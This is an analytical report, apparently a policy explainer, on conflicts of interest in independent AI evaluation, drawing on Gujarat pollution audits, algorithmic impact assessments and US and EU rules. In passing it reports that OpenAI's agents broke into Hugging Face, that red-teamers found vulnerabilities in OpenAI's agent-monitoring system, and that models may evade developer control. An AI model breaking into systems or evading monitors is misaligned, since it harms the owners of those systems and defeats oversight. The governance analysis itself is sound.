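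About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that plants in the reformed group also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The overall effect was partly due to a few very dirty plants in the ordinary group, and it fell to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings.

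The share of plants within the legal limits barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution. They had the most to fear from an accurate report. When the regulator's own inspections found a reading more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or ordered its electricity cut off in over 70% of cases. It did so in under 10% of cases where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest auditing therefore reduced pollution where the regulator was likely to act, and seems to have done little elsewhere.

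The experiment tested all the reforms together, so it can't show which of them produced the results. The accuracy bonus may have mattered, because auditors' readings in the reformed group rose by 0.26 standard deviations just as the bonus began. Higher fees alone are a poor explanation, because the researchers estimated that taking the measurements properly added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs, while the average fee rose by only 21,000. They also estimated costs of $1,300 per plant against benefits of $7,300, but called these numbers far from definitive. Two years may be too short to reveal new forms of cheating, such as collusion between auditors and the people who check them.

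### Consultants who write environmental assessments

The Gujarat auditors measured pollution from working plants, whereas the consultants who write environmental impact assessments (EIAs) predict the effects of projects that don't exist yet. Duflo and colleagues believe that India's national EIA system has failed because of the same conflict of interest. Their evidence is a former environment minister's complaint that "the person who is putting up the project will be preparing the report". The minister was well placed to know, but his remark doesn't measure how biased the reports are.

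The bias in consultants' forecasts would be difficult to measure. An engineer can repeat a chimney reading within two weeks, but nobody can check a groundwater forecast until the mine has operated for years. By then the consultant can blame any error on a drought or a change in the mine's design. Consultants therefore have more room to be optimistic than auditors do, and their bias is probably no smaller. The US Interior Department's demand for all the supporting studies helps because it lets an official redo the analysis without waiting for the mine.

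### What carries over to AI

An AI evaluator that wants more work has the same reason to please its client as a Gujarat auditor had. The experiment shows how much this incentive can matter even when the rules provide for certificates, rotation and severe penalties. It also shows that better terms can make the same people more accurate, so reformers don't need to wait for a new profession of evaluators who are unusually willing to displease their clients.

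But there is no comparable evidence that AI evaluators invent results, and it would be unfair to assume that 29% of their findings are false. The Gujarat auditors were mostly selling a cheap document that the regulator hardly read. The best-known AI evaluators publish under their own names and depend on their reputation with researchers and donors. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation gives better incentives in markets with few auditors, but add that recent American history shows reputation isn't enough without regulatory oversight.

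Several features of the Gujarat system have no AI equivalent yet. Plants had to submit an audit, although about 30% of those in the sample did not. AI developers can mostly go without an audit, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that they consequently "have all the bargaining power". An honest AI report goes to the developer, which may ignore it, whereas the Gujarat regulator could close a plant. In the year before the study, it had disconnected the utilities of about 10% of the plants that submitted audits.

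The measurements differ as well. Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant and a standard way of measuring it. AI has few agreed limits, and a review often ends in a judgment about whether the safeguards are good enough. Back-checks would still suit part of the work. A second team could rerun a hacking test on the same version of a model and compare the scores, if the developer had kept that version available. Checking a judgment about the developer's safety culture would be much harder.

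### How AI evaluators are funded

METR, which studies whether developers might lose control of their AI agents, has gone furthest in refusing the industry's money, though it does get free use of the companies' models. It is funded mainly by donations from foundations, individuals and pooled charitable funds, and it cannot accept gifts from employees of frontier AI companies. It has a small contract with the European AI Office, and Britain's AI Security Institute is among its supporters.

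In August 2026, OpenAI brought in two METR employees and a contractor to report on how its agents had broken into Hugging Face. METR took no payment for this, according to CNBC. But OpenAI had still chosen METR, and METR needs developers to keep inviting it back.

METR isn't short of money. In August 2026, it announced in its *Updates* that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. That is about five times the $13.6 million in total contributions that CNBC reported for 2024, though donors may spread their commitments over several years.

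METR is short of staff. It had 20 employees in March 2024, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, and still had fewer than 50 full-time staff by October 2026. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that it struggles to hire enough researchers despite its funding, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* Between 22 September and 5 November 2026, METR published four reviews of work at Anthropic and OpenAI. For one of them, a single METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. They found new vulnerabilities, which suggests that even a tiny team can be useful and that a larger one might find more.

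Anthropic pays directly for the embedded assessment by Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. NPR reported that Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses, and that neither company mentioned the possible conflict in its press release. The arrangement is new, and there is no sign that it has affected any findings. But reviewing a client while earning money from it in another line of business creates the kind of conflict that contributed to the collapse of Arthur Andersen.

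Anthropic doesn't defend direct payment as a permanent solution. It said publicly that the work was urgent, that no settled system existed for funding independent evaluation, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. It was also discussing embedded evaluation with METR and other nonprofits, which planned to pay for their own pilots. Paying their own way would make the nonprofits more independent, but charitable donors would then be paying for a very rich company's safety checks.

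Investors have also become interested in evaluators. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests how well models do industry-specific tasks, told CNBC that it had grown from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and raised $40 million in August. Investors eventually expect revenue. An evaluator has a reason to be accurate if it earns that revenue by selling results to businesses choosing between models, but it has a conflict of interest if it sells its services to the models' developers.

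### Remedies and their objections

Koivula and Tlaie want the leading AI companies to pay into a common fund that would select and pay the assessors. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million a year at 2025 spending levels. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, rotate the assessors and give them a protected way to report interference. Two contributions of $50 million would exceed the total METR raised in its record six months of fundraising.

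Under the fund, developers would no longer choose or directly pay their assessors, which is a large improvement. But a company could stop contributing after a bad report, or keep contributing but refuse to let the assessors see anything important. Only a law could make both the contributions and the access compulsory, and the fund would then be closer to a tax.

Assigning evaluators, either at random or by official choice, stops a developer from shopping for a lenient one. Random assignment suited Gujarat, which had dozens of audit firms trained to take the same readings. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for outside verification of AI, told NPR that a few dozen organisations worldwide evaluate AI. They specialise, so a random draw could assign biologists to examine a hacking tool. A regulator could instead choose a suitable specialist, but it would need enough expertise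 to choose well and enough independence to choose someone strict.

Assessors also need time to learn how a developer works, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year for clients this complicated. Developers could object to trusting strangers with an unreleased model. Their concern is reasonable, since METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including one in which attackers stole a key for using public models. METR believes that neither incident exposed sensitive information, but an assignment scheme would need strict security rules. Brundage and colleagues recommend the more modest step of having every auditor work under the same standard terms, so that a company gains less by shopping around.

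Freedman told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators that rely on the large AI companies for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff". Fathom wants governments to license verification bodies, which the FRONTIER Act, now before Congress, would do. But the Gujarat auditors were licensed too, and a licence only helps if somebody checks the holder's work and is willing to withdraw the licence. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modelled on the nonprofit board that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

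Disclosing conflicts of interest is the easiest remedy, and some evaluators have adopted it voluntarily. AEF-1 includes questions about such conflicts. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that people working on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with AI company employees. Brundage and colleagues would make disclosure of financial relationships mandatory. But a reader who learns that an evaluator has a friend at OpenAI can't tell how much to discount the report. Disclosure is most useful when someone can act on it, for example by replacing the evaluator.

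**Cooling-off periods.** Brundage and colleagues also want people to wait before moving between AI companies and auditors, in either direction. Waiting would make auditors less likely to be swayed by the hope of a future job. It would also give former employees time to sell their shares, which Koivula and Tlaie note they usually can't do immediately. But it would be a heavy burden in such a small field. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers. Barnes left OpenAI and founded METR in the same year, 2022, so a strict one-year rule would have delayed the field's best-known evaluator. A narrower rule seems better. Evaluators would sell their shares and stay away from a former employer's models for a time, but they could examine everyone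 else's.

### Public or private evaluators

A government could also do the evaluations itself. Its employees don't depend on developers for business, and taxes can cover their salaries whatever they find. A government is the only evaluator that can give itself a legal right to examine a model, although the British and American institutes still rely on developers' consent.

Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors, both nonprofit and for-profit, because they don't want to rely entirely on governments to have the necessary expertise, capacity and speed. The group includes staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could expect more work under this proposal, so the argument should be read carefully. But the concern about capacity is sound, since the American institute's $10 million a year is less than METR alone received in 2024.

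Governments also have their own interests. A ministry that wants its country to lead in AI may not welcome a report that delays a leading company's model, and a new president or minister can cut an institute's budget or change its priorities. Venkatasubramanian's question about the business drying up therefore also applies to public evaluators, who depend on politicians for funding.

Gujarat's experience offers some support for combining private and government assessment. The court introduced private auditors because government inspections seemed to be failing, and the regulator had about 20,000 plants to watch. When the private auditors failed too, the reform kept them but took away the plants' control over their selection and pay, and had someone else repeat a fifth of their readings. In AI, private evaluators could likewise do most of the testing under assignment and fixed pay, while a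 government institute repeated a sample of their tests. The institute would need far fewer people than if it tested everything itself. But it would need access to the same models, because a developer that could refuse access could choose which results the institute checked.

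## Public input in algorithmic impact assessments

Professional evaluators test what a system can do, but they seldom hear from the people it will affect. The algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) is the best-known attempt to include those people by adapting environmental impact assessment to software. In an AIA, the organisation that builds or buys a system looks for the harm it could do before putting it into use, then publishes the findings or reports them to a regulator. Most systems assessed this way help with one kind of decision, such as who gets a loan or a job interview, so they are much narrower than a frontier model.

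### What software kept from the environmental original

The legal scholar Andrew Selbst argues in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021) that an AIA has two purposes. It should make builders think about social effects while they can still easily change the design, and leave a record of their choices and reasons.

Selbst uses hiring software to explain why the record matters. Software can't directly measure whether someone is a "good employee", so its builders must choose something it can predict, such as sales, length of service or performance scores. Each choice may favour different groups of applicants. In a discrimination case, a court may need to know whether the employer could have used a fairer version. When Selbst was writing, employers had no regulatory incentive to test the alternatives or record why they rejected them. An AIA would produce that evidence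 before anyone sued.

He sorts the assessments that governments and scholars had proposed or adopted into three main models, which differ widely in how much of the environmental procedure they keep.

| | Proposals based on US environmental law | EU data protection assessment | Canadian questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Open-ended answers, possibly hundreds of pages | Description of the data processing, its justification and its safeguards | About 60 questions in 2021, mostly multiple choice |
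| Publication | Yes | Recommended, not required | Yes |
| Public input | Notice and a chance to comment | Views of the people affected, "where appropriate" | No general comment period |

*Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, by Reisman and colleagues at the research institute AI Now, is the best-known proposal of the first type. Published in 2018, it proposed that public agencies assess their own systems and let outside researchers review them. Affected communities could then examine the agencies' claims and judge whether using a system was acceptable at all. The proposal keeps most of what the environmental procedure offers the public, but Selbst points out that such proposals tend to cover government agencies, which are used to asking for comments, and would mostly not apply to private companies.

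The European model does cover private companies. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, an organisation must do an assessment if its use of personal data is likely to put people's rights at high risk. A data protection authority can demand the document and fine the organisation, but the public has much less power because the organisation doesn't have to publish even a summary.

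People can still influence a data protection assessment through public criticism. In April 2020 Germany's public health authority announced an app to trace contacts of people with COVID-19. Critics published their own impact assessment, and scientists signed an open letter. The authority then changed how the app would handle data, as Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2021) recounts. The critics had no formal right to be heard. They probably succeeded partly because a voluntary app is useless if people don't trust it enough to install it, whereas a company whose software screens job applicants doesn't need the applicants' trust.

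### Data & Society's case for an outside forum

*Assembling Accountability*, by Emanuel Moss and four colleagues, compares impact assessments in five fields: the environment, city budgets, human rights, data protection and privacy. It follows the political scientist Mark Bovens in defining accountability as a relationship between an "actor" and a "forum". The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

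In environmental approval, the company that wants to build is the actor and the agency that grants the permit is the forum. A software company that assesses itself and decides what to do about the findings is both actor and forum. Data & Society therefore concludes that voluntary audits and promises of transparency can do some good but are not accountability. The same objection applies to frontier developers, which make their own release decisions.

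The report identifies ten components that every assessment procedure must specify, including what triggers an assessment, when it takes place, who carries it out, who can see the documents, whom the assessors consult and how people obtain redress. None of the existing AIA schemes dealt adequately with all ten. The report offers no template, on the grounds that a broad range of participants should agree on the arrangement. This is consistent with its argument but not very helpful to a legislator, who still has to decide which participants to invite and what happens if they disagree.

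Its argument for involving the public depends on a distinction between impacts and harms. An impact is something an assessor can measure, such as a difference between a hiring program's error rates for men and women. The harm is that someone unfairly loses the chance of a job. Assessors can only measure the harms they have thought of, and some harms occur even when the software works perfectly. For example, better facial recognition should lead to fewer wrongful arrests, but it may also frighten people away from protests. An accuracy test would not reveal that harm, but people who have stopped going to protests could tell the assessor about it.

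Interviewing the right people isn't enough to give them influence over an assessment. In 2018 Facebook hired a consulting firm to assess its effects on human rights in Myanmar, from which more than half a million Rohingya had fled to Bangladesh. The consultants visited the country and interviewed about 60 people, including some whose rights may have been affected. Their published report described effects on rights such as security and privacy but never used the word "refugee". Facebook could choose which recommendations to follow. The people interviewed therefore had no way to correct the report's account of what had happened to them or to make the company act on it.

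Data & Society warns that consultation can fail in three other ways. It may exploit people by taking their time without recognition or pay, it may be perfunctory and have no effect on the outcome, or it may exclude people who can't afford to take part or don't know that a system affects them. This lack of awareness is probably a bigger problem for software than for a quarry, whose neighbours can see the site. A job applicant may never find out that a program rejected her.

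### Selbst on what companies will do with the duty

Selbst expects little from companies but thinks an AIA could be worthwhile anyway. He argues that only the company knows its system well enough to assess it, so any law has to rely on the company's cooperation. But the company wants to make money and avoid being sued, and its staff will interpret a vague duty with those aims in mind, perhaps without anyone intending to evade it. Selbst concludes that AIAs will achieve their first purpose, better design, only in organisations "motivated by social obligation rather than mere compliance".

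Half-hearted compliance can still serve the second purpose, because lawmakers can learn from even an incomplete record. Selbst also draws on sociological research finding that companies in an industry tend to copy one another, so a few leading companies could make good documentation normal. He advises regulators to build on the documents engineers already write and to ask for information at points where development naturally pauses.

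Selbst raises two objections to his own proposal. First, some uses of AI, such as facial recognition, may be dangerous enough to regulate directly without waiting for more information. Second, reformers may get only one chance to pass a law, and using it on impact assessments would then be a mistake. He answers that rules made without that information would be partly guesswork and would meet more resistance from industry. This answer is more convincing if a second law is likely to follow soon.

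Selbst's first purpose, better design, protects the people on whom a company uses the system. The second, a record, mostly helps the public later, when a court hears a case or a legislature writes a stricter rule, and only if someone outside the company can read it. Frontier developers' system cards fit this second purpose fairly well, since some companies began publishing them voluntarily and others followed. They don't meet Data & Society's standard, because a reader who finds a gap in one has no forum in which to raise it.

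### Canada's questionnaire

Canada was the first country to put an AIA into practice. Its Treasury Board, which oversees government spending, issued the Directive on Automated Decision-Making in 2019. The directive binds federal agencies but not private companies acting on their own behalf.

An agency completes the questionnaire at the design stage and again before the system goes live. It explains why it wants to automate the decision (by ticking boxes such as "backlog" or "efficiency") and answers questions about the stakes, the data and the role of human staff. Each scored answer earns points, and the total puts the system in one of four levels. Higher levels bring stricter duties, such as the peer review required above the lowest level, which can come from government experts, academics or a contractor. The agency must publish the results of the assessment, so Canadians can find out that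 a system exists and how risky the agency thinks it is.

Selbst describes the questionnaire as quick and efficient, and an official can finish it without commissioning a study of several hundred pages. But critics cited by Data & Society complain that a yes or no doesn't show how the official reached the answer, or whether anyone with relevant expertise was involved. One question is whether the project is subject to extensive public scrutiny or frequent litigation, and a campaigner against the system might answer that differently from the agency that wants to use it.

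The question about scrutiny also gives the public indirect influence. If answering yes adds points, loud opposition can move a system to a higher level, which brings a stricter review. Otherwise, people can only read the published assessment and complain to the agency, a politician or a court. Officials don't have to collect or answer public comments before the system starts.

Agencies also have some control over whether the directive applies to them. Canada's defence department used software to assess the diversity of job candidates and decided that it didn't need an AIA because the software didn't make the final decision about anyone. The federal privacy commissioner criticised the department for this, and Selbst noted in 2021 that it was unclear how often agencies completed the assessment when they should have. A department that skips the assessment leaves no document, so outsiders would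 need a complete list of the systems in use, as well as the assessments, to measure compliance.

### Patients' workshops in the NHS design

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, designed a procedure that gives the public a much larger role. Its *Algorithmic impact assessment* (2022) was written for England's National Health Service (NHS), which planned to let researchers and companies apply to use a national collection of medical images. For example, a company might request thousands of chest scans to train software that detects lung disease.

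Each applicant would first assess the possible harms and benefits on its own, and NHS staff would filter out unsuitable applications. The remaining applicants would present their projects at a workshop of patients and other members of the public, who would discuss what could go wrong and for whom. A patient might ask what happens if the software misses a tumour that a radiologist would have caught. Applicants would have to revise their assessments based on the workshop, and a data access committee would read the revised versions before deciding whether to release the images. The design also called for publishing the finished assessments and updating them later.

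The workshop couldn't veto an application, but its concerns would reach a committee that could. The applicant therefore couldn't simply set the patients' concerns aside, as a company can after a consultation it runs itself. This resembles environmental approval, and it depends on the applicant needing something that a public body controls. A company that already had enough scans from private hospitals would have no reason to apply and would never meet the patients.

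The NHS announced in 2022 that it would try the procedure. A trial would have to test whether patients find it hard to challenge a confident engineer, and whether a panel that meets many applicants gradually starts to think like them. Using new people each time would avoid the second problem, but organisers would have to explain medical AI from the beginning at every workshop.

### New York City's hiring audits

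New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, applies to private employers and relies on public disclosure. An employer may not use an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races, or how it scores them. The employer must post a summary of the results online and tell candidates in the city that it uses the tool.

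Strictly speaking, this is an audit, not an impact assessment. It examines one fixed question, whereas Selbst wants open-ended ones, and nobody consults job applicants about other possible problems. The law sets no limit on how large a difference between groups may be, so an employer could publish an alarming result and keep using the tool, although it might then be sued under ordinary discrimination law.

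For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search 391 employers' websites as a job applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit.

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. Some probably don't use such tools. The law also covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and each employer initially decides whether its own tool does. An employer can therefore decide that it is exempt and post nothing, and outsiders can't tell it apart from an employer that is ignoring the law. The study's title refers to this problem.

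New York's state comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city had reviewed 32 companies for compliance with Local Law 144 and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors who looked at the same companies found at least 17 possible cases. The city relied heavily on complaints, but applicants can't complain about a tool they don't know about. The law gives applicants some information if their employer decides that it applies, but no say in whether or how the employer uses the tool.

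### Public input at AI companies

AI companies have also asked the public for its views without being legally required to. The earliest good evidence about this comes from *Going public*, by Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023), who also worked at the Ada Lovelace Institute. Between September 2022 and January 2023, they interviewed nine people working in commercial AI labs and three outside experts.

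The twelve interviewees liked the idea of public participation but could describe very little of it. The method they mentioned most was consulting people outside the company, who were generally specialists, not members of the public. The sample is small, and ChatGPT was released partway through the interviews, so the study is now mainly of historical interest. But Groves and colleagues had mostly picked people known for their interest in the subject, so if even they knew of few examples, there probably weren't many.

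The obstacles were partly practical. Participation cost money, few staff had the skills to run it, and nobody was clearly responsible for it. Companies also had little reason to publish what they learned. One interviewee said five years of bad headlines about the industry hadn't affected share prices or revenue. The same person recalled being told after one exercise to "go back and get a different answer". The study concludes that participants received no power over decisions.

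People find it harder to comment usefully on a general-purpose model than on a particular product, because they can imagine using the product. One interviewee had brought members of the public together to discuss AI models in general, but the discussion lacked focus and the company saw no useful result. A consultation on a frontier model would have the same problem unless the questions were about specific uses.

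In June 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that experiments with public involvement in technology, ran a larger exercise with 1,000 Americans representative of the country's population in age, gender, income and region. OpenAI agreed to be a "committed audience", meaning it would attend a discussion, consider the results and respond to them, but did not have to adopt any of them.

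For the Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), participants saw two statements at a time about making AI safe and chose the one that mattered more to them. They could also add their own. The final pool had 136 statements, 92 from the organisers and 44 from participants. Each statement's score was based on how often participants chose it. The top five all came from participants, which is a good argument for letting people submit statements as well as choose between them.

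The winning statement, with a score of 67, was that people should fully understand AI systems and not rely too much on something they don't understand. A call for sufficient regulation came second with 66. When the organisers grouped the statements into 15 categories, oversight, understanding and governance came first, ahead of every specific risk. Misuse was the highest-ranked risk, and worries about excessive regulation came last.

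The Collective Intelligence Project concluded from this that Americans "categorically reject" a Wild West approach to AI, which seems too strong. The scores are relative, so a score of 67 doesn't mean that 67% of people agreed. The lowest-ranked statement proposed getting rid of regulations and letting AI "run wild", wording that even a committed libertarian might not have chosen. And the two highest categories contained only five statements each, so one popular statement could raise the score of a whole category. A safer conclusion is that, given these choices, people cared more about whether someone was in control than about any single danger.

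The organisers also removed statements they thought nobody could act on, such as a participant's view that humankind should not be "dabbling in AI AT ALL." This made the exercise more practical for OpenAI, but it excluded the most basic objection. An American environmental impact statement, by contrast, has to cover the option of doing nothing.

Six participants later joined a discussion with OpenAI. One compared her dependence on ChatGPT to the way satellite navigation had stopped people from learning their way around. Another discovered during the meeting that he couldn't "teach" his chatbot, because chatbots don't generally learn from conversations with users. He wished this information were easier to find. His comment suggests that a consultation on AI has to start by explaining the technology, much as a European developer has to supply a non-technical summary of its environmental report.

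The project's six recommendations included tests for overreliance, monitoring of a model's effects after release and permanent forums for public input. OpenAI agreed that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation. It pointed to work it was already doing and promised in general terms to support research and partnerships in line with the report. It did not name any test it would add or release it would reconsider, and it remained free to decide what to do about the topics that participants had helped to list.

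Two other exercises led to changes that outsiders can identify. Also in 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the resulting principles. It later added one of these principles, on respect for disability rights, to the rules it used to train its Claude 3 models. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people in several countries about how its models should behave. It compared their answers with its Model Spec, which sets out the behaviour it wants, and revised parts of it where the two differed.

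These effects are larger than anything the Canadian questionnaire or the New York audits guarantee to the public. But the companies chose the questions, decided which answers to accept and could have stopped at any point. They asked how a model should behave once people were using it, and neither asked whether a particular model was safe enough to train or release.

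## What the law requires of outside review

AI companies decide for themselves what to ask the public, but several laws and codes now regulate how they use outside experts. These laws and codes cover testing a model, auditing whether the developer follows its own rules, and judging whether those rules are good enough, and a developer can do well on one of these but badly on another.

### Testing, compliance audits and adequacy reviews

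Testing measures what a model does, such as whether it helps with a cyberattack. A compliance audit checks whether the developer kept the commitments in its safety framework. An adequacy review assesses whether keeping those commitments would make the model safe enough.

Suppose a developer's framework allows a release only if the safeguards block at least 95% of requests for help with biological weapons. An evaluator tests the model and finds that the safeguards block 95.5%. A compliance auditor then confirms that the company ran the test before launch and that the right executive approved the result.

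An adequacy reviewer could still object to the 95% threshold. If each request had an independent 5% chance of getting through, someone who tried 20 requests would have about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower. But the compliance auditor has no reason to raise the problem, since the company kept its promise.

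A compliance audit also gives developers a reason to promise less, because a modest or vague framework is easier to follow. An adequacy review reduces that incentive, but the reviewer has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and there is little agreement about that.

### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, but does not itself require outside evaluators. The commitment to use them is in the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which independent experts drafted for the European Commission. Signing the code is voluntary and gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. The Act's duties for new general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later.

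Under Appendix 3.5 of the code's safety and security chapter, a signatory must, in addition to its own tests, have independent external evaluators test the model for systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. The signatory appoints these evaluators, who must have expertise in the relevant risk and experience testing models.

The code makes two exceptions. A signatory does not need outside evaluators for a risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model, which broadly means one whose risks it already understands and accepts. It may also proceed without them if it started looking early and could not find anyone qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The code's example of a proper search is a public call open for 20 business days.

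Both exceptions are reasonable in principle. Repeating every outside test for a minor update would waste the time of the few people who do this work, and a developer can't appoint evaluators if there are none. But the developer is the first to judge whether an exception applies.

The developer must explain its use of an exception in a report on the model, which it normally submits to the EU's AI Office by the time of release. The AI Office also receives any available reports from the outside evaluators. Signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as is necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive material. A published summary must describe the risk assessment results and the safeguards in general terms, but the code doesn't require the developer to publish the evaluators' own reports.

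### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, mostly requires disclosure. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must publish a safety framework that includes how it uses third parties to assess both catastrophic risks and its measures against them. Before or when it releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report that includes the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

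These duties don't require a company to hire an evaluator. A company that used none would apparently have to disclose this, but could still release the model. A July 2025 draft of the bill would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement before passing the bill.

New York's RAISE Act, amended in 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the amended act as using the same template as California's SB 53. A company that already prepares the documents SB 53 requires should therefore have little new to do about outside reviewers in New York.

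Two other California bills from 2025 concern the reviewers. SB 813, as introduced, would let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Each body would propose its own method for deciding whether a developer had reduced the risks enough, so this would be a form of adequacy review. Certification would be voluntary, and developers that obtained it would gain some protection in lawsuits over harm caused by their models. That protection might attract developers, but it would also give them a reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

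California's AB 1405 would create a public register of AI auditors. Auditors would have to enrol before carrying out any audit required by state law, and people could report auditors' misconduct to the state. The bill would not itself require any developer to have an audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (July 2026) found that neither California nor New York law had an equivalent of the compulsory audit that Illinois had just adopted.

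### Illinois's annual audit

Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. It largely follows the same template, but also requires frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the preceding year to hire an independent auditor each year. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

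The law firms agree that the audit requirement takes effect in 2028 but disagree on which other duties start then. Wilson Sonsini includes the duty to have a framework, whereas McDermott Will & Schulte's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026), written before the governor signed the bill, lists transparency reporting.

The Illinois audit is a compliance audit. The auditor evaluates whether the developer follows its own framework, whether its internal controls work and whether there are material gaps, according to MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*. The developer hires the auditor, who must not have a financial interest in it. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report and send them to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, according to the technology distributor Carahsoft.

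The audit will probably be most useful for catching failures that testing misses. For example, an evaluator who has access only to a model can't tell whether the company ignored its own security rules while training it. But the audit happens once a year, regardless of when the developer releases models. If an auditor finishes in March and the developer releases a much more capable model in April, the next audit may come almost a year after the release.

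The ban on financial interests would exclude an auditor who owns shares in the developer, but not one who hopes to be hired again.

### The White House accord

Six companies signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The deadline for hiring the auditor is 31 December 2026, a year before the Illinois duty begins.

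President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. It pairs internal controls with an external auditor, which suggests a compliance audit more than testing. The rigor of the audit will depend on the standard the auditor applies. If the company designed the controls, the auditor can find that they work as intended, but can't do much if they were intended to achieve too little.

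### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American proposal for outside review is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which three Republicans and three Democrats in the House sponsored in July 2026. It would make both compliance audits and adequacy reviews compulsory, though only for the larger developers. As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has three tiers, and developers in the higher tiers also have the duties of those below:

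- A *frontier developer* has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Before or when it deploys a new model, it must publish a transparency report that covers how far it used third parties to assess the model.
- A *large frontier developer* has also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past 36 months. It must publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year.
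- A *very large frontier developer* has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the same period. It must also hire a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO).

The revenue test for the top tier could exempt a dangerous company. A company might spend $12 billion in three years but earn only $4 billion because it keeps its best model for internal research. It would need a compliance audit but no adequacy review, even if its model were more capable than any its competitors sell. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write the rules, and this official could raise the thresholds but not lower them.

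A large developer would need a compliance audit every year, with the first due within a year of the bill's enactment or within 90 days of the developer first qualifying, whichever is later. The developer could choose and pay the auditor, but neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result. The auditor would report any material departures from the framework, assess the developer's internal controls, and disclose its methods and any conflicts of interest. The developer would have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

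An independent verification organisation (IVO) would examine a company's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards and judge whether they reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, including risk from models the company uses only internally. To get a licence, an organisation would have to submit a plan describing its tests and methods. The Under Secretary would have to find that the organisation is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate.

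The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain causes, such as a model helping with a weapon or evading its developer's control. An IVO's main task would therefore exclude most of the slower social effects that other reviewers look for, including addiction to AI.

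Safeguards are acceptable under the bill if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. This test allows some alarming models to pass. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion is an expected loss of $1 billion, and a developer could easily claim larger benefits than that for a popular model. A reviewer might reasonably give extra weight to the worst outcomes, but the bill includes no method for doing so.

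The benefits and risks may also fall on different people. Unlike a European environmental authority, the private organisation that makes the initial judgment would not have to consult anyone who might be harmed.

An IVO would report at least every six months. A developer that received a report on 1 March would have until 15 March to tell the IVO how it will carry out the recommended corrections. The IVO would then have seven days to give its opinion on whether the response is adequate. By 31 March, the developer would have to send the government the main findings and this opinion, and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the original report.

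The IVO would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not delay or soften an unwelcome finding before officials saw it. This improves on a commissioned assessment that goes only to the client.

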